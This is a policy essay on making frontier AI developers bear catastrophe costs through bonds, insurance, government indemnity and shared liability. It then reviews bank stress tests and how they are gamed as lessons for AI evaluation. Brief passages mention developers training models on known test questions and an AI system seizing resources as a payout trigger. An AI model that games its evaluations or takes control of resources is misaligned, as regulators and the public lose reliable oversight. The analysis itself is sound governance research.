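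Regulators have often required companies to set aside too little money for cleanup. When the owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992, the state held a bond of less than $10 million for a cleanup that has cost more than $150 million. Some states also let financially strong coal companies "self-bond", or promise to pay without setting anything aside. Two of those companies, Alpha Natural Resources and Arch Coal, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. Wyoming held about $900 million of their self-bonds and agreed during the bankruptcies to priority claims worth up to $136 million. A highly valued AI developer would probably ask for the same exemption.

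Bonds have reduced harm in at least one industry. The economist Judson Boomhower found that when Texas tightened its bond requirement for oil and gas producers in the early 2000s, about 6% of them left the market immediately. Those that left were mostly small and were more likely than the others to have poor environmental records. Smaller producers that remained reduced their output slightly, and groundwater pollution and other environmental problems fell sharply.

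Car insurance provides contrary evidence. Economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that when more American drivers had insurance, more people died on the roads. This fits Shavell's theory, because insurers at the time could not watch their customers drive.

Nuclear operators build up funds over their plants' working lives to pay for dismantling the plants. These funds can fall short if costs rise or investments do badly. In Britain, the estimated cost of dismantling one group of stations nearly doubled in about 16 years, and the government had to add £5.1 billion to the fund in 2020.

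The US covers nuclear accidents through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now requires two layers of funding. Operators must buy $500 million of liability insurance for each nuclear site. If an accident costs more, the operators of every large reactor share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, paid in yearly installments of at most about $25 million. With some 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide what else to pay the victims.

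The second layer has never paid out. Claims and legal costs from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, well within the first layer. The Fukushima accident in Japan has cost well over $100 billion, including cleanup, enough to exhaust both layers several times over.

In the Act's early years, the government promised to cover damage that exceeded a plant's insurance, and charged each plant a fee. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that the fee depended only on the plant's maximum power output. It therefore gave operators no reason to run their plants more carefully.

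### What insurers cover now

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the insurance that AI developers can already buy. Trout works for a company that insures AI. Professional liability policies may pay if a model gives a customer wrong information or writes faulty code, and general liability policies may pay if a model built into a physical product injures someone. Few of these policies mentioned AI, but brokers expected them to cover most of the AI losses seen by 2025.

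These insurance policies would not cover a catastrophe. Almost all exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake. In Trout's example, a company with a limit of $5 million per claim suffers a data breach and faces 50 lawsuits. It receives at most $5 million in total, because all 50 arise from the same error. A fault in a widely used model could likewise harm millions of people and count as one error.

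Insurers have since begun to withdraw from ordinary AI losses too. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that they appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found the market split, with many policies still not mentioning AI, which was likely to lead to disputes. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers hadn't checked whether they were affected, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls on the US government to help build an AI insurance market, mainly so that businesses will adopt AI faster.

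Anthropic warned investors about the same problem in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company said that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) notes that insurance has already failed to cover all of the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that Anthropic has given some unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses.

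Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much themselves, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, though it has promised to spend far more than that on compute. For these companies, the judgment-proof problem (owing more in damages than they can pay) begins only at losses larger than insurance could cover.

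Trout therefore expects insurance to do little about the problem at the biggest developers, though it should help at smaller ones. Trout sees more value in insurers correcting other errors, such as founders' overconfidence and a reluctance to pay for safety research that rivals can copy. An insurer could fund that research itself, inspect its customers, and refuse to cover a company that ignored its standards.

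### Six ways to make developers pay

The proposals for AI differ in who supplies the money and who decides how much.

| Design | Who pays | When | Who sets the price | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital requirement | The developer's owners | Before any harm, as sales grow | A regulator | Losses or damages that the developer has to pay |
| Government indemnity | The developer pays fees, and the government pays victims | A fee before each training run | A government agency, using a survey of experts | A disaster for which the developer is liable |
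| Mandatory mutual insurance | Developers, through premiums | Before any harm | An insurer owned by its customers | Liability for a catastrophic accident |
| Catastrophe bond | The developer pays interest, and investors bear the loss | Investors pay in at the start | Investors, using a safety index | A court award, a measurable event or a total of industry losses |
| Risk bond with self-written terms | The same | The same | Investors, using auditors' ratings | An event that the developer has defined |
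| Shared residual liability | The other developers | After a catastrophe | A formula based on riskiness | Damages that the responsible developer cannot pay |

The capital requirement copies bank regulation most closely. A developer would hold capital equal to a percentage of its revenue from each model, with higher percentages for riskier models. The percentage might range from 1–3% for a narrow model whose behavior engineers can formally verify to 35% or more for an autonomous model whose reasoning nobody can check. Supporters hope that shareholders would then place a higher value on companies that make models easier to verify, long before any court case. Critics reply that bank capital covers a bank's own financial losses, whereas the worst harm from misalignment would fall on other people and would not be mainly financial.

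A requirement of this size would also change little. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so 35% of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $11 billion. The company already has more than ten times as much on hand, most of it from investors. The rule would have to be much stricter, or tied to the harm a model could do instead of revenue, to make a difference.

Trout's 2024 proposal would tie developers' fees to potential harm. Any developer training a model above a compute threshold would have to join a government program and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover damages from disasters too large to insure. An agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate its likelihood in regular surveys.

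To encourage honest answers, the survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts how others will answer. Experts earn a bonus if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 40% of experts put the risk above 1%, but the average prediction was 25%, those 40% earn a bonus. In theory, experts earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most others do too. A developer could still lower its fee by understating the risk, so the agency could ignore each developer's answers when it calculates that developer's fee.

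The fees would go partly to safety research. Trout suggests a matching formula that favors projects with several backers. It adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If four developers give a project $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million, but if one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula rewards research that the whole industry finds useful, but it also gives companies a reason to split one contribution among several names.

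A fair fee can equal a firm's entire worth, as it would for the firm worth 100 with an expected harm of 100. That fee is right if the firm's work brings society less than 100 of benefit, and a government should expect such firms to close. Trout also recommends basing the fee on effective compute. If the fee depended on nothing else, two developers with equally large models would pay the same regardless of how careful each was. The old fee on nuclear plants worked in much the same way.

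In 2025, Trout preferred a private version in which the law would require a few large developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally through one specialized mutual. A mutual with no competitors would have less reason to underprice the risk to win customers. The law would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure, because a developer insured this way is only promising to pay itself.

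### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside both the AI and insurance industries. Insurers already use them to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a special company, which keeps it in safe assets. They receive interest every year and get their money back at the end of the term unless a specified disaster happens first. If it does, some or all of the money goes toward the damage.

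AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) applies this to frontier developers, with rough figures. The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year on average. For a novel risk they would want that 2% back plus four to six times as much again:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year.

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Developers with better scores on an independent safety index would pay less interest.

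At this size, the effect on a developer's behavior would be slight. A developer that halved its payments through better safety would save $5 million a year, equal to about 80 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. It also suggests that a government could make minimum cover a condition of a developer's license.

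AI Frontiers also argues that the bonds would be informative even if nobody bought them, because a lack of buyers might mean that developers had underestimated the danger. But it might equally mean that investors couldn't estimate the risk at all. One of the main attractions of hurricane bonds is that they rarely lose money at the same time as the stock market. AI bonds lack this advantage, because an AI catastrophe would probably make technology shares fall on the same day.

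Risk bonds with self-written terms are more flexible because each developer would define in advance the bad outcome that triggers payment, which avoids a fixed legal list that could soon be out of date. Supporters expect investors to demand higher interest from a developer whose terms are weak. This seems right if the terms are vague, because vagueness adds uncertainty, but not if they are narrow. Investors lose their money when a bond pays out, so they would accept lower interest if almost nothing could trigger payment. A developer could therefore make its bond cheaper by covering less, and a regulator would have to set minimum coverage.

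### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes something like the second layer of Price-Anderson. If a developer caused a catastrophe it could not pay for, every other frontier developer would have to contribute. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, under a formula that might use compute, model size and AI revenue.

Friedman's main hope is that developers would monitor one another, since they know much more about AI than regulators do and can react faster. They might share safety tools, agree on outside audits, or form a mutual insurer that gave better cover to members with higher standards. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect and grade one another's plants, though fear of losing public support may explain that better than shared liability does.

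Suppose five firms are each worth 100 and each have a 1% chance of causing harm of 10,000. Under ordinary liability, each expects to lose 1. Under shared liability, each also loses everything if any of the other four causes a catastrophe, which adds about 4 to its expected loss. A firm that develops a method for halving the risk still saves only 0.5 if it alone uses the method, but saves about 2.5 if all five do, so it has a much stronger reason to give the method away.

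The allocation formula makes no difference in this example because the harm is large enough that every firm loses everything. It would matter for a smaller catastrophe. If the harm were 200, the responsible firm would pay the first 100 and the others would split the rest, so a safer firm might pay 10 while a riskier one paid 40.

Shared liability may encourage a company to take more risks, because its rivals would pay for some of the damage. Friedman's simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has used up its own money. But this could destroy a developer whose staff were needed to contain the damage or were close to a safety breakthrough. Friedman therefore considers having rivals contribute before the company's money runs out, with their contributions treated as loans. A large enough catastrophe could still bankrupt every frontier developer at once. Price-Anderson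 avoids this by limiting what each operator pays per year, but under a similar limit for AI, victims would wait longer and receive less money.

### What the law requires

No AI law in force appears to require a frontier developer to buy insurance or post a bond. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act don't. The European Parliament called in 2020 for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI systems, but the European Commission left it out of the liability directive it proposed in 2022, then withdrew the directive in 2025. The closest existing rules cover particular products. California, for example, makes companies that test self-driving cars prove that they could pay $5 million in damages.

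The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It would greatly increase developers' liability for harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Developers would be strictly liable, meaning victims would not have to prove that a company had been careless. Everyone in the chain of development could owe the full amount, so if a small company adapted a large developer's model, victims could sue the large developer.

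The bill does not require a developer to show that it could pay. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary released in July, presents strict liability as a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. It also describes possible harm too large for any insurer to absorb. At that scale, a developer would owe far more than it had, and further liability would not affect its decisions.

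For such a company, strict liability can even be a weaker incentive than ordinary negligence law, as Shavell showed in 1986. Suppose the firm worth 100 could halve its risk by spending 0.8, and courts considered that reasonable care. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the firm only 0.5, so the firm doesn't take it. Under negligence law, a careful firm owes nothing, so the precaution saves the whole 1 and the firm takes it. The institute answers that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratories. That is a strong argument for compensating victims, but the bill would deter more if it also required insurance.

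As drafted, the act might prevent developers from insuring against their liability. One clause, meant to stop developers from pushing this liability onto customers, cancels any contract that requires "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to cover a developer's liability under the act. An insurance policy is such a contract. The drafters probably didn't intend this, and one sentence exempting insurers would fix it.

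### Prices without a record of losses

Every design except shared liability needs someone to estimate the risk in advance, and the price depends heavily on that estimate. If investors expected to lose 0.5% a year instead of 2%, the interest rate under AI Frontiers' formula would be 2.5–3.5%. If they expected to lose 8%, the rate would be 40–56%, and few developers would pay it.

Insurers have worked with poor information before. They agreed to cover nuclear plants in the 1950s, when there was almost no accident record, and Trout also examines how they have priced cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism. Even a badly wrong price can be better than none. If the firm worth 100 had a 1% chance of causing harm but an insurer estimated 0.2%, the insurer would charge 20 for full cover. That is a fifth of the correct price, but still 20 times what the firm would expect to pay without insurance.

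The greater danger is a premium that doesn't reflect a developer's precautions. Shavell's condition for compulsory insurance was that the insurer could see how careful its customer was. To do that, an AI insurer would need deep access to a developer's models and staff. Without it, developers would pay much the same premium however careful they were.

### Disputes over cause

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that a developer was careless, but they must still show that its model caused the harm. If a criminal used a chatbot, a textbook and a stolen password to shut down a power grid, the developer would argue that the chatbot's contribution was minor. It would be even harder to assign responsibility for harm caused by interactions among many companies' AI agents, and Trout doubts that developers would be liable for much of it.

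A bond can avoid some of these disputes by paying out on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources. Victims would get money quickly, but the bond might pay out when no harm had occurred or fail to pay out when it had. A payout based on the whole industry's losses would also avoid the question of blame, but it would weaken each developer's reason to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests a compromise in which a technical event moves the money into a separate account and a court decides whether to release it.

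### Money that cannot do safety work

A developer cannot spend money held in a trust on research. If it deposits $10 billion in government bonds that earn 4%, when it could have earned 15% by investing in its own business, it gives up $1.1 billion a year, which might otherwise have paid for a lot of safety research. With insurance and catastrophe bonds, insurers and investors put up the money in return for a fee, so the developer's own money isn't tied up. In Trout's government program, some of the fee comes back as research funding.

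A company with Anthropic's funds could afford both the deposit and the research, but the burden would be heavier on a newcomer. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but has an expected harm of only $100,000. Requiring the owner to have $2 million would exclude someone who could easily pay for the expected harm and might have run the plant well. Insurance excludes fewer people because they need only the premium, which a company can pay by borrowing against its future profits.

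Excluding some firms can be beneficial. In Texas, the producers that left were more likely to have harmed the environment, and a developer that no insurer will cover perhaps shouldn't train a frontier model. But an insurer controlled by the leading developers would have a commercial reason to refuse their competitors, so someone independent would have to hear appeals.

### Harm too large for any payer

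Friedman compares a possible AI catastrophe with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and with the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of Katrina's cost | Share of the pandemic's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI catastrophe bonds, upper estimate | $0.5 billion | 0.4% | 0.003% |
| US nuclear accident pool | $16 billion | 13% | 0.1% |
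| Most insurance one company can buy | $20 billion | 16% | 0.1% |
| Anthropic's money on hand | $131 billion | All | 0.8% |
| Spare funds of all US property and casualty insurers | $1.1 trillion | All | 7% |

Bonds, insurance and shared liability could compensate the victims of a disaster on the scale of a hurricane if governments made them much larger than first proposed. A pandemic would overwhelm all of them, and money would be useless after human extinction. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic raises this possibility in its filing.

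Supporters reply that these instruments could help prevent some harms too large for them to cover. Precautions against a $10 billion accident, such as better monitoring of AI agents, may also make a much worse one less likely. Developers would pay Trout's fees before training a model, so the fees don't depend on anyone being able to pay after an accident. For extinction risk, the fee would act only as a tax on creating the risk.

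Another reply is to charge for near misses. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when a developer causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The company would still be in business and able to pay. Suppose the firm worth 100 has a 20% chance of a near miss, as well as its 1% chance of catastrophe. To make it face the full expected harm of 100, a court would have to charge 500 for the near miss, but the firm has only 100 to pay. Its expected payment therefore rises from 1 to about 21, or about a fifth of the expected harm. The firm could pay the full amount only if near misses were more frequent and the payment for each was smaller.

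Trout's 2024 paper raises several objections to Weil's proposal. The proposal would use punitive damages in an unprecedented and possibly unconstitutional way. Smaller harms that predict catastrophes might be hard to find, and juries would have to guess how closely the two were related. A developer might get better value from good lawyers than from safety work. It would also have a reason to hide its near misses, which regulators and other developers badly need to know about.

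Advance fees could take near misses into account without putting a price on each one. Experts would read the incident reports before estimating the risk of the next training run, and a developer that reported and fixed a problem might pay less than one that reported nothing. The heavy penalty would be for concealment, which is easier to prove in court than the odds of a disaster that didn't happen.

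## How bank stress tests work and how they have performed

Bank regulators invent a severe recession and calculate what it would do to each large bank. They do this because the next recession may be quite unlike the last. The problem is harder for AI, because nobody can estimate the cost of the next disaster from a record of past ones.

### From a scenario to a capital buffer

The Federal Reserve first writes a scenario for how unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables would change over nine quarters. Barr (2025) explains in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that unemployment in the scenario always reaches at least 10%, so the rise is steepest when the economy is doing well. Because borrowers rarely default in a boom, a model based on recent data could underestimate their risk.

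Banks then send the Federal Reserve detailed data on their loans and securities, and the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate their losses and income. Because it applies the same scenario and models to every bank, it can compare banks in ways that no single bank could.

Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of $500 billion and capital of $60 billion, a ratio of 12%. The models might project this:

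| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Capital at the start | 60 |
| Losses on loans | −28 |
| Trading losses | −6 |
| Income before losses | +18 |
| Capital at the lowest point | 44 |

The lowest projected ratio is 44 ÷ 500, or 8.8%. Regulators use the lowest point because a bank that fails in the fifth quarter cannot benefit from a recovery in the ninth. They also assume that the bank does not shrink. Otherwise a bank could do well in the test by planning to stop lending, which would make a real recession worse.

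The result sets the bank's stress capital buffer, which the Federal Reserve's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020) introduced:

stress capital buffer = (starting ratio − lowest ratio) + one year of planned dividends,

with a minimum of 2.5%. If the bank plans to pay dividends worth 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is

(12% − 8.8%) + 0.6% = 3.8%.

Adding this to the 4.5% minimum gives a requirement of 8.3%, or $41.5 billion. The bank has $60 billion, so it can keep paying shareholders freely. If its ratio fell below 8.3%, the payout limits would begin.

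This formula still applies in 2026, but the buffers are out of date. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists 33 banks, whose buffers will stay the same until 2027. The buffers range from 2.5% to 11.5%, with Deutsche Bank's main US company having the highest. Fourteen banks are at the 2.5% minimum, two of them only because they have not yet received a buffer based on a test. If the formula gives a bank 1.8%, its buffer is still 2.5%, so it can take somewhat more risk without needing more capital.

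### The 2009 test and the money behind it

US regulators ran their first such test in early 2009. Investors could not tell which banks had fatal losses on mortgages, so they distrusted all of them. Regulators tested 19 institutions against a recession deeper than forecasters expected and published the result for each one. Ten needed a total of $75 billion in additional capital and had six months to raise it. According to Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time, nine raised it privately. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, got it from the government.

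The regulators could be harsh because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper for Microsoft, Judge considers this money critical to the test's credibility. Announcing that a bank is short of capital can cause it to fail, because lenders and depositors rush to get their money out. In 2009 they had less reason to rush, since the Treasury could fill any gap that private investors would not. Because regulators had found more than half of the institutions short of capital, investors could believe their finding that the rest had enough.

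Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied how bank share prices moved around the announcement, adjusting for market-wide movements. They found that investors had mostly guessed which banks were short of capital, but not by how much. Shares did worse at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected, which suggests that the results gave investors new information. Barr also reports that the cost of insuring against large banks' defaults fell back to its level before the worst of the crisis. But the government was guaranteeing bank debt and lending heavily in the same months, so nobody can say how much of the recovery was due to the test.

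The same problem could arise in AI. If a regulator found that a developer could not safely withdraw a dangerous model, publishing the result might alarm customers and alert attackers to the weakness. The regulator would need help ready, such as engineers to send in or a substitute service for hospitals that relied on the model. Without that, officials would be tempted to set an easy test or withhold a bad result.

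### Europe's false reassurance

In July 2011, the European Banking Authority published stress test results for 90 banks. Eight failed, with a combined shortfall of only €2.5 billion. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed with a projected capital ratio of 10.4%, more than double the 5% it needed. By October it had collapsed, and the governments of Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to break it up.

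Dexia relied on short-term borrowing, which lenders stopped renewing as they grew nervous about its holdings of southern European government debt. The test measured capital rather than a bank's ability to keep borrowing, and its scenario did not include a government default. Europe also had no common fund like the Treasury's. Each government would have had to rescue its own banks, and several could not afford to, so officials had a reason to avoid finding large shortfalls.

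The European Central Bank took over in 2014 and did better. It checked the value of the banks' assets before applying a stress scenario and cut that value by €48 billion. It then found that 25 of 130 banks were short of capital, by a total of about €25 billion. The improvement may be due to the central bank's independence or its more thorough data checks. Europe was also calmer by then, so bad results were less dangerous.

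### When a bank could fail for poor management

From 2011, the Federal Reserve also judged how well each large bank understood its own risks. Each bank had to project its income and losses with its own models, and supervisors examined those methods and how managers planned for a capital shortage. If they found serious weaknesses, the Federal Reserve could object to the bank's plan and restrict its payouts, however much capital it had. In 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's plan to buy back $6.4 billion of shares, although Citigroup had passed the numerical test.

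Banks complained that this part of the test was subjective. Many held extra capital because they could not predict what supervisors would object to. In 2020, when the Federal Reserve introduced the stress capital buffer, it dropped the qualitative objection and moved the assessment into ordinary bank examinations. Barr now thinks the wider change may have reduced the value of the tests, because officials consider fewer facts about each bank when they set its capital.

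The complaint had some merit, since a bank can check a sum more easily than a supervisor's opinion of its managers. But the qualitative part tested whether a bank would notice trouble in time and know what to do, which the capital ratio cannot show. It also protected the numerical result, because a bank that cannot add up its own exposures sends the regulator bad data. For an AI developer, this part of the test may well matter more than the numbers, since a company can have billions in the bank and still have no engineer with the authority to take a model offline.

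### Scenarios that miss the real shock

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after a sharp rise in interest rates cut the value of its bonds. It was not yet in the annual stress test, and the test probably would not have revealed the problem anyway, because interest rates did not rise abruptly in the 2022 scenario.

Hrung and Rothenberg (2023), in *Comparative stress testing in the U.S. and Switzerland*, trace this to how the Federal Reserve builds its scenarios. The Fed starts with a rise in unemployment, then sets everything else to fit a typical recession, in which interest rates fall. They calculate that since 1948 the correlation between changes in unemployment and changes in short-term interest rates has been −0.10, or −0.20 excluding the years after 2008. Correlations this weak give little reason to rule out a recession with rising rates. Hrung and Rothenberg, who work for a bankers'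 association, suggest starting some scenarios from inflation or interest rates instead.

Even that might not have been enough. *Stress Testing*, congressional testimony by former Federal Reserve analyst Feldberg (2024), cites a bank lobbyist's calculation that higher rates would also have raised Silicon Valley Bank's projected interest income, offsetting some of its losses. Feldberg thinks a simpler rule would have worked better. The Basel Committee has a standard for the economic value of a bank's equity, which is roughly its assets minus what it owes, both valued at current interest rates. A bank breaches the standard if a sudden change in rates would reduce that value by more than 15% of its core capital. Silicon Valley Bank's annual reports showed that a two-point rise in rates would reduce it by 22% in 2020 and 35% in 2021. The percentages have slightly different bases, but Feldberg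 has no doubt that the bank would have breached the standard, which US regulators had never adopted.

Credit Suisse, which collapsed the same month, had been through several stress tests. Its US business had recently passed the US test, and the bank presumably passed the Swiss tests too, although the Swiss supervisor does not publish its results. Shortly before UBS took over Credit Suisse, the supervisor stated that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements. But clients had lost confidence after years of scandals and losses, and depositors can leave a bank even when it meets its capital requirement. Switzerland also had about four full-time staff working on its two domestic stress tests, compared with more than 40 in the United States and over 300 for the euro area.

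In *Stressing the Stress Tests*, Sarin and Schuermann (2025) propose testing more banks, using several scenarios, valuing all securities at market prices and testing whether banks could keep their funding. They suggest running three to five scenarios and averaging each bank's two worst results. If a bank's capital ratio fell by 1.4, 2.6 and 3.2 percentage points in three scenarios, its result would be a fall of 2.9 points. Under this method, a bank would find it harder to do well by preparing for only one kind of recession.

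### How banks adapt to a known test

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee US mortgages, are the clearest example of the danger of predictable tests. Their regulator tested them from 2002 to 2008 and reported that they had plenty of capital. They later needed $191 billion from the government.

The law required the regulator to publish its whole model. Feldberg cites three Federal Reserve economists who found that the regulator never updated the model's estimates, even though mortgage lenders had relaxed their standards. The economists thought publication was part of the reason, because any important change would have required a cumbersome public process. The harshest scenario was also too mild, since it assumed house prices would fall by 13% and they actually fell by 18%. Publication was therefore probably not the only problem, and a more independent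 regulator might have updated the model anyway.

Banks have also found ways to improve their results without becoming safer. In the late 2010s, some bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. Suppose the example bank bought contracts that would pay $2 billion in the scenario. Its capital would fall by $14 billion instead of $16 billion, and its buffer would drop from 3.8% to 3.4%, so it could pay out another $2 billion to shareholders. But the contracts last only a few months. In a real downturn, the bank would have to renew them when everyone else wanted the same protection, at a price it might not be able to afford. Barr says these hedges cut projected losses by billions of dollars at some banks before supervisors dealt with the problem.

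Stress test results can become predictable even when the model is partly secret. The economists Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala compared the losses that the Federal Reserve projected for the same banks in 2013 and 2014 and found them almost perfectly correlated. Banks' risks may have changed little in a year, but if last year's results predict this year's so well, a new test adds little information and a bank can plan around it.

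### The dispute over publishing the test in advance

Bank trade groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024. They argued that a test that determines how much capital a bank needs is effectively a regulation, so the public should be able to comment on its models and scenarios before they are used. The Federal Reserve had promised changes before the suit, and in October 2025 it proposed to publish the models and scenarios for comment. ABA Banking Journal (2025) quotes Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, as saying the tests had suffered from limited transparency, excessive swings from year to year and the lack of a meaningful way to appeal.

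The banks have a reasonable case. An error in a secret model could cost a bank billions of dollars in capital, and the bank might never find the error. If the model were public, outside economists could find mistakes that the regulator's staff had missed, including mistakes in the banks' favor.

Barr (2025), the only governor to vote against the October proposal, warned that the test would give "illusory comfort". He expects comments to weaken the models over time, because banks will object to the parts that raise their requirements and keep quiet about the parts that underestimate risk. Banks might also crowd into whichever assets the published model treated most leniently, so an error in the model would affect them all at once. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected, in comments reported by Banking Dive, that a stress test is meant to provide the opposite of certainty.

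The Federal Reserve approved the changes by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models, and it will average each bank's last two results when it sets the buffer. The averaging begins in 2028 so that every result in the average will come from models the public has commented on, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the worse one will count.

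The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half. Most of that reduction comes from averaging, because when a new result replaces the one from two years ago, the average moves by only half the difference between them. But averaging also halves the response to a real increase in risk. If the example bank's buffer would have been 2.6% on last year's result and is 3.8% on this year's, the average is 3.2%. In the year after it became riskier, the bank therefore needs $3 billion less capital than it would under its latest result alone. Adriana Kugler, then a governor, voted for the proposal but raised the problem of outdated information, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*.

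The Federal Reserve (2026) published the results of its latest test in June, but they did not affect any bank's buffer. Barr (2026) had voted against freezing the buffers and wanted to use the new results to set them.

| | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 22 | 32 |
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in national output | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
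| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% |
| Fall in the banks' combined capital ratio | 1.8 points | 1.6 points |

In the 2026 test scenario, the banks lost $708 billion, and their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2%. The fall was smaller than in other recent years, partly because banks had recently earned more interest and the models assumed that much of this income would continue in a recession. All the banks passed and then paid out record amounts in dividends and share buybacks. The banks may be very strong, or the test may have become too easy. It is impossible to tell which from the results, because no recession as severe as the scenario has followed.

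Barr would rather separate the test from the capital requirement. The Federal Reserve would set buffers by ordinary regulation, high enough to make up for removing the test-based requirement, and run stress tests with secret and varied scenarios to look for weaknesses. Since the results would no longer set a bank's buffer, the legal argument for publishing the models would disappear. Buffers would fit each bank's risks less closely, so Barr would let the Federal Reserve impose individual requirements in exceptional cases.

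This part of the dispute seems the most useful for AI. A developer whose legal obligations depended on a test score would demand to see the questions, and would probably have some success in court. Once it had them, it could train its model on them much faster than a bank can rearrange its loans. A regulator that used test results mainly to decide where to investigate could more easily keep its questions secret.

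### Effects on lending

Stress tests raise the amount of capital banks need for loans that do badly in the scenario, which should lead banks to make fewer of them. The economists Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman compared corporate loans by tested banks with loans by other banks and found that the tested banks cut back their lending, particularly to riskier borrowers.

Another group of economists, led by Kristle Cortés, studied small business loans. The banks most affected by the tests lent less and charged higher interest rates. They withdrew mainly from places where they had no branches, and raised rates mainly where they had branches and knew the borrowers. But total small business credit did not fall, because smaller banks that were not tested took over some of the market.

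Less lending to risky borrowers is partly what regulators want, and these studies cannot show whether the loans banks stopped making were good ones. The move to smaller banks is more worrying because it shifts some of the risk to banks that aren't tested. If a test made large AI developers more cautious, some customers might likewise move to a smaller developer that no regulator examines.

### Starting from the loss

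A reverse stress test identifies events that could cause a given loss, instead of calculating the loss from a given event as an ordinary stress test does. In 2026, the European Central Bank used this method to study geopolitical risk. It asked banks to describe plausible events that would reduce their capital ratios by three percentage points.

For the example bank, three points is $15 billion. Its staff might start by looking for losses in the countries and industries where it lends most. Suppose a blockade closed a shipping route, and exporters defaulted on $6 billion of loans. Energy prices then rose, and the bank lost another $5 billion on loans to manufacturers. The staff might find the remaining $4 billion in a foreign subsidiary that a hostile government could seize. A regulator who wrote one scenario for all banks would probably not have thought of that subsidiary.

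The method uses what a bank knows about itself, and managers have to look for a cause of the loss before they can dismiss it as unrealistic. It is much less suitable for setting capital. Every bank in the exercise loses the same three points, so the regulator has to compare banks by judging how likely their events are. A bank that wanted to look safe could describe only far-fetched disasters, so the regulator would need to know enough about the bank to suggest more likely ones.

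Reverse stress tests suit risks with no useful history, so they are promising for AI. A developer's staff may not know how likely their company is to leave a dangerous model running, but they can probably describe what would have to go wrong first.

### Who should run the test

Before 2008, private rating agencies did something close to stress testing when they judged how safe mortgage securities were. The banks that created the securities paid for the ratings. A few large banks supplied much of the business, so an agency that was too strict could lose an important customer. Agencies also helped banks design the securities they later rated, and many of the top-rated ones failed. An AI evaluator faces similar pressure if it depends on fees from a few developers, or if it tells them in advance what it will test.

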